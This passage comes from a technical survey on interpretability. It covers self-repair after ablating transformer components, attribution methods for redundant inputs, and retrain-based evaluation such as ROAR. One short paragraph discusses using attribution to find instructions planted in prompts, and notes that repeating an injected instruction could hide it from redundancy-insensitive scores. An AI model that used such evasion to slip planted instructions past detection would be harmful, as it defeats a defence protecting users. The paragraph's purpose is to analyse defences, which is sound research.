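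Rushing and Nanda still think ablation can find the most important heads, because a researcher assembling a circuit only has to decide which heads belong in it, and a few heads matter far more than the rest. A head with a direct effect of 2 still has a total effect of 0.6 after 70% repair, well above the 0.05 of a typical head. They accept that this reasoning fails if repair fully offsets or exceeds the direct effect, which may happen on narrow tasks, and that ablation may misclassify borderline heads.

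The first exception is serious because researchers often study circuits on narrow tasks. On the name task in GPT-2 small, for example, ablating all three name mover heads lowered performance by only 5%. Researchers working on such a task can't rely much on an average over general text.

Why models repair themselves is unclear, since nothing ablates their heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break a component, so that models with some tolerance for damage do better, but they call this conjecture. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer improves a draft of the final prediction, so if an early head fails to do a task, the residual stream still contains the information that the task needs doing, and a later head can respond to it. They report as evidence that backup heads began to copy names when they received the input that the name movers normally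 get. But they also note that some heads with basic tasks do not seem to be repaired, which counts against the idea. These include induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text.

### Removing one component to find another

If a later component makes up for the loss of an earlier one, a researcher can look for it by ablating the earlier one first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a score. Let $S$ be a set of components that the researcher has already identified, such as the name movers, and let $u$ be any other component. Write $z_0$ for the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ for the logits after ablating a set $M$. The effect of ablating $u$ is

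$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad \text{with } S \text{ present}$$

$$\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}} \qquad \text{with } S \text{ already ablated}$$

and the score is the growth in the size of this effect:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Each $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. $\mathcal{E}$ reduces the list to one number by taking its variance, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, and averaging over the prompts. If all the logits rise by the same amount, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0, because the probabilities do not change. A head that has the same effect with and without $S$ also scores 0, even if that effect is large.

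The second measurement is necessary because a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with an example, which in simplified form is

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is 1 when $S$ is present and 0 when it is ablated, and $b$ is the activation of a backup. Another component, $n$, does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, $b$ and $n$ are both 1.

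| Measurement | Backup $b$ | Irrelevant component $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation with $S$ present | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation with $S$ ablated | 1 | 0 |

A score computed from only the first three rows cannot distinguish $b$ from $n$. The proof covers scores computed separately for each component, so it does not rule out methods that use the model's weights or compare the activity of several components.

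In this example, the zero for $b$ correctly describes the intact run, because $(1 - q)b$ is 0 and the backup adds nothing. The zero for $S$ is misleading, because ablating $S$ leaves $y$ at 1 even though $S$ had supplied the whole output. The score helps a researcher see this by identifying the component that compensated for the loss of $S$. However, a high score does not show that the model used that component before the ablation.

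### How the score sums interactions

When $S$ contains a single component $s$, the change $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$ is the negative of the interaction between $u$ and $s$, as defined earlier for pairs of inputs. For the capped sum $\min(1, a + b)$, ablating $b$ has an effect of 0 while $a$ is present and 1 after $a$ is ablated, so the change is 1.

With several components in $S$, there are also interactions among three or more. Gong and colleagues define the interaction of a set $T$ as

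$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |A|}\, \delta_A$$

where $\delta_A = z_0 - z_A$ is the effect of ablating the whole set $A$. With this definition, the effect of ablating any set is the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, where the "interaction" of a single component is simply its own effect. Ablating $u$ after $S$ has the effect $\delta_{S \cup \{u\}} - \delta_S$. Every interaction that does not involve $u$ appears in both terms and cancels. What remains is the effect of $u$ alone plus its interactions with members of $S$, so

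$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

With three name movers in $S$, each candidate head has seven such interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs, and one with all three. The subtraction gives their sum, so there is no need to measure each one separately. For each prompt, the method needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts in six minutes on one GPU.

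Positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum and leave a score of 0. The method also depends on choosing the right $S$. A researcher who knows only that ablating a head has no measurable effect, and not which components might compensate for it, does not know which ones to ablate first.

### Results and controls on GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the same name task. In their version, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 2.57, and ablating the three name movers reduced this margin by only 0.28, to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues labelled rose from 0.57 to 1.68. These heads were already contributing in the intact model, so real backups are less dormant than the one in the proof.

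The test was whether the score ranks these eight backup heads above the other 133 candidates. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best score from the intact model alone, a corrected gradient score, reached 0.665, and ablating each head by itself reached 0.603. Ranking the heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.758, so comparing each head's effect with and without the name movers improves the ranking considerably.

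The main figure is based on only eight labelled heads. If one of them were ranked at random instead of at the top, the ROC-AUC would drop by about 0.06. The reported uncertainty of 0.004 reflects variation across sets of prompts, not the small number of heads.

The labels also favour this kind of score, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers first, and conditional co-ablation looks for much the same thing. Scoring heads by how much their direct contribution changes, which is even closer to the original procedure, gave 0.971. A score based on which heads are active together reached 0.93 without relying on ablating the name movers. The comparison with 0.665 may therefore overstate the need for a second ablation.

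Two controls make the result more convincing. The first tests whether any similar damage would have made the same heads stand out. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, how much harm ablating them did, and how far the output shifted. With these sets as $S$, the average ROC-AUC was 0.40, no better than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

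The other control tests whether the heads carry out the repair. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact run so they could not compensate. Freezing the eight labelled backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a spread of 0.37 between trials. The highest-scoring heads may therefore include repairing heads that the labels leave out, in which case some of the score's apparent errors are not errors.

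The evidence outside this task is weaker. The score's ranking of heads correlated positively with their measured share of the repair in eleven of twelve test cases, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation across the twelve was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the score to choose heads to add to induction circuits in eight other models. Adding these heads worked better than adding randomly chosen ones in all eight models, but better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

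### Taking over or letting go

When a component is ablated, a later component can compensate by taking over its work or by no longer cancelling part of its output, and a small total effect means something different in each case. In the anti-erasure example, the head adds 1 and the neuron subtracts 0.7, so the head's net contribution in the intact model is 0.3, which ablation measures correctly. If a backup takes over instead, the head may have supplied the entire output in the intact model and still score near 0.

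In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent self-repair comes from components that respond to the ablated one whether or not there is an ablation. An ordinary ablation changes a component by a single amount, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after a failure from one that responds in proportion to the change. So they changed the component by different amounts while models judged whether statements were true or false. The models were versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

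In each model, they first found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal values, and at $\lambda = -1$ they have the values they take on a matching statement of the opposite kind. At $\lambda = 0$ they sit halfway between, so they no longer separate true from false. Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later part of the model, $r$, contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

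$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

They call $r$ a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative, which means that $r$ contributes more as the original signal weakens. The contribution of a component that switches on after a failure would stay level at first and then rise. They fitted the lines at 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which the contribution varied. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

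These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. Several counterweights opposed the right answer in the intact model but supported it once the signal had changed enough, so they gradually took over some of the work rather than merely ceasing to oppose the answer. Ahmad and colleagues did not choose the 52 counterweights at random. They chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion could be different elsewhere in the model.

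### Measurements on larger and newer models

If larger models repair themselves less, an ablation with no effect is better evidence in those models that the component was unused. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues tested whether larger models do repair themselves less in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). They used the name task and six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name, starting with the strongest. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they compared the models at the point where the ablated heads' direct contributions added up to 0.5.

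| Measurement, in logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Fall in the margin | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Suppression of the answer in the intact model | about 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the smallest model, ablating the retrieval heads raised the margin slightly, so someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads were useless or mildly harmful. In the largest model, ablating them lowered the margin by about three-quarters of their contribution.

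The last row explains much of the difference. Both models have heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. This suppression weakens when the retrieval heads are removed, and the small model has far more of it to release. The other attention heads also compensated less in larger models. In a separate comparison at a slightly higher level of damage, they offset about 80% of the loss that remained after this release in Pythia-410M, but only 9% in Pythia-12B. Gupta and colleagues also checked the trend in OPT, another family of models, but only on this task.

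Results from other models are mixed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads had very little effect in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, the biggest models in which compensation was this extreme. Ablating a larger group of related heads, 184 of the 720 in GPT-2 large, did destroy the behaviour, but it also badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text, so that result is hard to interpret. The small effect of ablating the five heads could come from redundancy as easily as from self-repair, which may be why Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads are not repaired.

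Chinchilla 7B does not fit a simple trend with size either. Its middle layers restored about 70% of the loss, while in Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, other attention heads compensated for only about a tenth of the loss that remained after the release of suppression. But the Chinchilla study used factual prompts and replaced the outputs of whole layers with outputs from other prompts, while the Pythia study used the name task and set the outputs of selected heads to zero. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

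Erasure, at least, seems to be common in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in unablated models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

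Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down to check that the next layer was reacting to it. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly when they increased it and less when they reduced it. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing contribution, which would partly restore it, especially in early layers. They warn that removing a whole layer's contribution creates states that the model never meets in normal use, and that this last effect may have a separate cause. GPT-2 has backup heads but did not show the correction between neighbouring layers, so self-repair does not depend on that correction. Their measure concerns directions in the residual stream, so it can't be converted into a share of the lost logit.

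### Tabular models

Some transformers lack self-repair. Tabular foundation models are transformers that read a table of labelled examples and predict the missing labels in a second table. An August 2026 study applied McGrath and colleagues' comparison of direct and total effects to four of these models. It covered 15 datasets with two possible labels each, resample-ablated one layer at a time, and measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong labels.

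In the study, each case is one layer on one dataset. A case counted as redundant if its direct and total effects were both close to zero, and as repaired if its direct effect was substantial but its total effect was close to zero.

| Model | Repaired | Redundant | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Mitra | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| TabICL | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| LimiX-2M | 11% | 16% | 73% |

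Ablations with almost no effect were common in these models, but self-repair was rarely the reason. No layer resembled layer 23 of Chinchilla 7B. The best linear fit between direct effect and compensation, in TabICL, explained 58% of the variance, but its slope was negative, whereas compensation would produce a positive slope.

The "redundant" column probably includes more than redundant layers, because unused layers and some layers that work only through later ones also score zero on both measures. Ablating one layer at a time can't separate these cases. If most of the 78% in TabFM came from unused layers, ablation would be correctly showing that they are unused, but if it came from layers that duplicate each other, ablation would be missing parts the model relies on. The study shows that transformers don't always have strong self-repair, but it is small and covers only one kind of prediction,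 so it doesn't show how common strong self-repair is outside language models.

### What would settle how general the effect is

The existing measurements are hard to combine because the experiments ablate different components (layers, heads or neurons), use different text (general or from a single task), and substitute different replacement values. Gupta and colleagues come closest to isolating one factor, since their Pythia models differ mainly in size, but they studied only one behaviour. The largest model in these experiments has 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to much larger systems.

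A more useful study would apply one procedure to many tasks and several model families, each at a range of sizes. Among components whose direct effect exceeds a fixed threshold, it would measure the share whose total effect falls below that threshold. This share would estimate how often ablation misses a component that contributed directly to the output. If the share fell as models got larger on most tasks, Gupta and colleagues' result would hold generally. If it varied more between tasks than between sizes, researchers would have to measure it for each new task.

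For components at earlier token positions, the study would have to measure the ablation's effect on the later component that reads their output. It would also need joint ablations to separate redundant components from unused ones. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, but a random sample of pairs would give a lower limit on how many components are redundant.

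## How should credit be shared among inputs that carry the same information?

Suppose a prompt states twice that a meeting is on Tuesday, and a language model correctly answers a question about the day. Score the output 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and assume that one statement is enough for a right answer. The attribution scores are then the same as for the capped sum. Leave-one-out gives each statement 0, Shapley values give each 1/2, and removing both statements lowers the output from 1 to 0.

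All three results are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone who wants a shorter prompt can use the leave-one-out scores, as long as they recompute them after each deletion. Someone who learns that the meeting has moved to Thursday has to correct both statements, and only removing them together shows this. Shapley values suit someone who has to divide a fixed total, such as a payment among the sources of an answer.

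Each source's share of the credit depends on what counts as one input. If one source states a fact once and another states it twice, counting each statement as an input gives each statement 1/3, so the source that repeats the fact gets 2/3 of the credit. Counting each source as an input gives them 1/2 each. Splitting credit can also distort a ranking. Suppose ten passages repeat a fact that adds 1 to the output in total, and an eleventh passage with different information adds 0.5. Each of the ten gets 0.1, so the eleventh ranks first even though its information adds only half as much to the output.

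None of these scores shows which copy the model used. An attention head may have taken "Tuesday" from the second statement alone, and checking this requires tracing the mechanism, as in the cases of preemption described earlier.

### The same score for OR and AND

Two statements of the same fact work like a logical OR because either is enough, while two facts that the model has to combine work like an AND. Shapley values give the same scores in both cases. The table shows the results when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0.

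| Function | Output with one input | Output with both | Shapley value of each | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

For a two-input OR, adding an input first changes the output by 1, and adding it second changes the output by 0. For AND, those changes are 0 and 1. The average is 1/2 in both cases, so a user who sees only the average can't tell whether removing one input would change the answer.

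Removing one input at a time distinguishes AND from OR, but it gives the inputs of OR the same score as inputs that the model ignores. The interaction defined earlier captures the difference directly, since it is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. However, it scores the pair, and a heatmap shows only scores for single inputs.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, examined how attribution methods treat these relations in trained networks. They built 21 small datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR is true when exactly one input is true) and added inputs that never affect the answer. They trained small transformers and convolutional networks on these datasets and applied 14 attribution methods. Their main results cover only the networks that classified all the test data correctly.

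When the formula is known, it is possible to list the inputs that are enough to determine each answer. Any one true input is enough to make an OR true, while an AND is true only if all its inputs are. A method fails on an example if it does not score every input in at least one sufficient set above every irrelevant input.

No method passed consistently. Integrated gradients had the lowest average failure rate, 26% with each class weighted equally, and the highest rate was 53%. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples, failed on 45% of examples. Every method had trouble with XOR.

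In Schwenke and Atzmueller's tests, many methods did worse when the answer required all the inputs than when any one was enough. That comparison favours the redundant case, where a method only has to rank one of the sufficient inputs highly. When they counted every relevant input instead, the gap shrank. GradCAM was an exception and did worse on redundant inputs.

The failure rates may overstate the methods' errors, because the formula determines what counts as relevant and a network may compute the answer in another way. Schwenke and Atzmueller think irrelevant inputs probably shift the numerical output slightly, even in a network that always answers correctly. A method that gives such an input a small score would then describe the network accurately.

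They also built a simple classifier that uses attribution scores as weights, and measured how often it reproduced the network's answers. For all 14 methods, the classifier did better with weights for pairs of inputs than with weights for single inputs. With attention, it matched the network 76% of the time using pairs and 60% using single inputs. Most of the methods score only single inputs, so the pair weights were averages of those scores over the examples in which both values occurred. Having more weights is itself an advantage, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which single-input scores do not distinguish OR from AND.

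### Giving duplicates no credit

Some researchers think that zero is the right score for repeated information. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), which scores a passage by the information it adds to everything else in the prompt:

$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j; T \mid C_{\setminus j}) + \varepsilon}$$

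Here $C_i$ is one passage, $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the prompt, $T$ is the model's output, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much better one can predict the output after learning what the passage contains, if one already knows the rest:

$$I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(T \mid C_i, C_{\setminus i})}{p(T \mid C_{\setminus i})}\right]$$

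The average covers many prompts, whereas leave-one-out compares two runs on a single prompt. If two passages in a prompt are exact copies, the rest of the prompt already contains the content of each, so the numerator is 0 for both and both score 0. Sengupta and colleagues prove this result and regard it as correct.

They argue that repeating a statement should not make it more important. If a prompt contains the same safety instruction five times, the model will usually behave as it would after reading it once, so a method that credits every copy measures how often the instruction appears. A reader may also mistake five highlighted passages for five independent sources. This objection applies to methods that credit each copy separately, as attention can. In the meeting example, by contrast, the Shapley values add up to 1 however many copies there are, and leave-one-out gives every copy 0.

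Suppose a prompt contains one fact and one instruction, each of which adds one bit of information about the output. RISE gives each a score of 1/2. If someone pastes in a second copy of the fact, both copies score 0 and the instruction scores 1, although the model's answer depends on the fact as much as before. As with the capped sum, someone who wants to know what the answer depends on would call the two zeros false negatives.

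How a method shares credit matters when looking for planted instructions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found them by looking for passages with high scores. Sengupta and colleagues worry that an attacker could gain credibility by repeating an instruction. But with RISE or leave-one-out, an attacker could hide the instruction by including it twice.

The paper is inconsistent about how credit should be shared. In its opening example, two people tell a walker to turn left, and the paper argues that the first should get the credit and the second almost none, but its formula gives both of them 0. One of its propositions also states that adding a redundant passage leaves the original passages' scores unchanged, which contradicts the result for exact copies.

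Scoring the copies as a group avoids these problems. For two passages $A$ and $B$ and the remaining prompt $R$,

$$I(A, B; T \mid R) = I(A; T \mid R) + I(B; T \mid R, A)$$

If $B$ repeats $A$, the group keeps its full score, the first term equals that score, and the second term is 0. This also gives the answer in the walker example, as long as $A$ comes first. The paper's appendix includes such group scores, but a user has to know which passages belong together, and this is hard to tell when the passages paraphrase each other.

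Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE on GPT-2 answering reading-comprehension questions. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and kept the cases where the answer stayed the same.

| Measurement | Attention | RISE | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting of credit among duplicates (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of rankings across versions of a prompt | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
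| Splitting among overlapping passages (lower is better) | 0.8445 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| Extra loss from removing top-ranked rather than bottom-ranked passages | −3.15 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

RISE had the least stable rankings, which Sengupta and colleagues say is expected because it moves credit away from duplicates. But attention split credit among duplicates even less than RISE did. RISE and leave-one-out have identical scores in the last two rows, so these tests support removal over attention, but not RISE over leave-one-out. RISE's figures are much better in a breakdown by type of change, with splitting of 0.06 to 0.10 and correlations of about 0.7, but these can't average out to the values in the table.

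In one example, the removal method gave the question 92% of the credit, and an approximation called RISE-Lite gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues count this in favour of RISE-Lite because removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. But a question the model needs is hardly redundant, and nothing obvious in the formula explains why it should score near 0.

### When the weights already contain the answer

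A passage can also duplicate information outside the prompt, in the model's weights. If the model learned a fact in training, either its weights or a passage that states the fact can be enough to produce the right answer, so removing the passage may change nothing. Shapley values don't help here, because the weights are present in every run. If the model gives the right answer with no passages, adding this one makes no difference, whatever order the passages are added in, so its Shapley value is also 0.

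Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) deliberately created this situation in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They fine-tuned language models on cybersecurity texts and compared them with the original models. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they assembled six relevant passages, three from the training texts and three from a collection they had held back. They ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

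Even before fine-tuning, the passages overlapped a great deal. In Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked highest was enough on its own to recover 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing it lost only 7% of that gain, because the other five passages made up for most of the loss. A test that only removes passages would have underestimated how useful this one was.

Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest values are close to chance.

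Fine-tuning affects a model in many ways, so the rankings could also have changed for reasons other than the new knowledge. The scores are more specific evidence. They tended to fall after fine-tuning for the three methods based on the probability of the response, as expected if the weights now duplicated some of the passages, but barely changed for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal states.

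Trinh and colleagues next tested whether the scores can be used to tell where a passage's information is stored. They labelled passages by score, assuming that a relevant passage with little effect duplicates information in the model's weights. The labels were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and the best result was 52%.

This test's design makes success unlikely because it uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context. The model needs neither kind of passage, so removing either should matter little. Both collections may also have been in the base models' original training data, which would make the labels less reliable. The result still shows that a low score can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from a relevant one that this model doesn't need.

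A system that discards low-scoring passages could lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that correctly describes an old version of a programming library. If the model answers from memory, the page scores near 0 even though it supports the answer. Readers who want sources for checking an answer need corroborative attribution, which identifies passages that support it, rather than removal scores.

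Language models may also fall back on knowledge stored in their weights when they write longer texts. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to select the prompt sentences that led to a given sentence of the response. To test it, they gave language models a list of facts about a person and asked for a biography based only on that list. They then deleted the facts the network had selected, had the models write again, and used another network to score how strongly the new text implied the original sentence.

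On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.51 with the selected facts deleted and 0.62 with only those facts present. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.57 and 0.80. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the high scores after deletion to knowledge stored in the models' weights.

Their other results make this explanation less certain. The score compares "implies" with "contradicts" and leaves out "neither", so a text that doesn't mention the fact can score around 0.5. They also measured the likelihood of the original sentence on a scale from 0 for an empty prompt to 1 for the full prompt. On Llama, it was 0.53 after they deleted the facts their method selected, but only 0.20 after they deleted the facts that shared wording with the sentence. Much of the likelihood that remained after the first deletion therefore probably came from facts the method missed. Biographies of invented people would be a cleaner test,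 since the model's weights could not supply the missing facts.

### Equally good models that use different features

Redundancy in the training data causes a related problem, because the data then doesn't determine which of two features a model will use. Suppose features $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value in the data. The models $f = x_1$ and $f' = x_2$ then make identical predictions on every example. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with a baseline of 0, occlusion and Shapley values both correctly give the scores $(1, 0)$ for $f$ and $(0, 1)$ for $f'$.

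*The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, generalises this to rankings of correlated features. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model, for example after retraining with a different random seed.
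- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. In the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, "complete" had a different meaning, that the scores add up to a change in output.

By the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if one model relies more on feature $j$ and another relies more on a correlated feature $k$. A complete ranking must place one of the two features higher, say $j$. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps $j$ above $k$ for every model, so it is not faithful to the model that relies more on $k$.

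The theorem's practical importance depends on how often such pairs of models occur. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that they are unavoidable when training is random and treats the two features alike, in which case each order should come up half the time. On a breast cancer dataset, a correlated pair swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

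The size of the imbalance within a model is harder to predict. For gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees built one after another, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ between the favoured feature's importance and the other's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features. At $\rho = 0.9$ the formula gives 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The theorem does not depend on this formula.

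To get a stable ranking, the paper recommends training many models with different seeds, typically 25 or more, and averaging each feature's importance across them. Two features that the training process treats alike then tie, so the ranking is no longer complete. The averages also no longer describe any particular model. In the example above, the average of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(1/2, 1/2)$, which is wrong for both $f$ and $f'$.

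The theorem still allows a faithful explanation of a single fixed model, since stability matters only when comparing several models. It also gives reason to doubt Trinh and colleagues' standard that a passage should keep its rank after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model relies less on the passage, a faithful ranking has to change.

Which property to give up depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know which features carry information about loan defaults can average attributions across models trained with different random seeds, because the answer shouldn't depend on the seed. An applicant rejected by one model needs to know what that model relied on. If it used income and ignored the correlated debt-to-income ratio, an average that ranks the two equally gives the applicant the wrong reason.

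## How much does the replacement value determine the result?

An image classifier takes a fixed number of pixel values, so occlusion must replace pixels rather than remove them, and the score depends on the replacement values. A language model accepts shorter text, but deleting a word also changes which words are adjacent and shifts the positions of later words. In both cases, the score measures the effect of substituting one input for another.

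A replacement that resembles the original can hide a network's dependence on a feature. Suppose a network recognises a beetle by its black shell, and a researcher uses black as the baseline. Occlusion and integrated gradients both give the shell a score of 0 because it already matches the baseline. With a white baseline, the shell could get a high score. Blur has a similar problem with large areas of one colour. Blurring a blue sky barely changes it, so a network that used the sky to recognise aeroplanes would hardly respond.

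A replacement that looks unlike anything in the training data can cause the opposite error, as with the grey square over an empty sky. People often call this error missingness bias. Blur can cause it too. Sagemüller and Verdier got better results by fading an image into its baseline than by blurring it progressively. They suggest that a heavily blurred image, which has no fine detail, may make a classifier behave completely differently.

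Deleting a word from a text can make it ungrammatical or change its meaning. Deleting "to" from "she wants to leave" creates a grammatical mistake, which may itself make the model less confident. Deleting "not" from "the hotel was not bad" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the score shows how the model responds to a bad review. Replacing "not" with a blank symbol avoids reversing the meaning, but the model may never have been trained on sentences with such a symbol in the middle.

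### Removing pixels and training again

A replacement value stops being strange to a network that has seen it throughout training. This is the idea behind ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It tests an attribution method as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
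2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

If the method finds the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall quickly as those pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues tested this with the ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of pixels removed, more than a thousand in total. For comparison, they also removed pixels in random order and in the order given by an edge detector.

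Retraining made a large difference when pixels were replaced in random order. On ImageNet, the original network's accuracy was 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the image.

In this test, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than the random order. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute 15 maps from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

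Hooker and colleagues argue that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because the altered images were unlike the training images or because they had lost information. The argument is sound, but the gap between 0.5% accuracy without retraining and 63.53% with it does not show how much of the fall came from the images being unfamiliar. The original network may have relied on many of the missing pixels, while the new one learned to classify images without them.

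### Why retraining answers a different question

In the earlier example of two features with identical values, the correct attribution for the model $f = x_1$ is $(1, 0)$. If a researcher removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and its accuracy does not fall. ROAR therefore gives this correct attribution the worst possible score.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the scores, and that accuracy may not fall until every feature carrying the same information is removed. They recommend removing different shares of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would reveal a redundant group. In the example, though, removing both features lowers accuracy in the same way whichever one the attribution ranked first. The drop shows that the pair contains useful information, but not which feature the original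 model used.

Their own test on artificial data illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label is "true" when $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain any information about $z$. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 in amounts set by $\mathbf{d}$, and each feature also has a little noise of its own, $\boldsymbol\epsilon$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares, then removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they treat as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they began to remove the four informative features.

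They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded a bad ranking. But the original model did use the uninformative features. With plenty of data, least squares gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}$$

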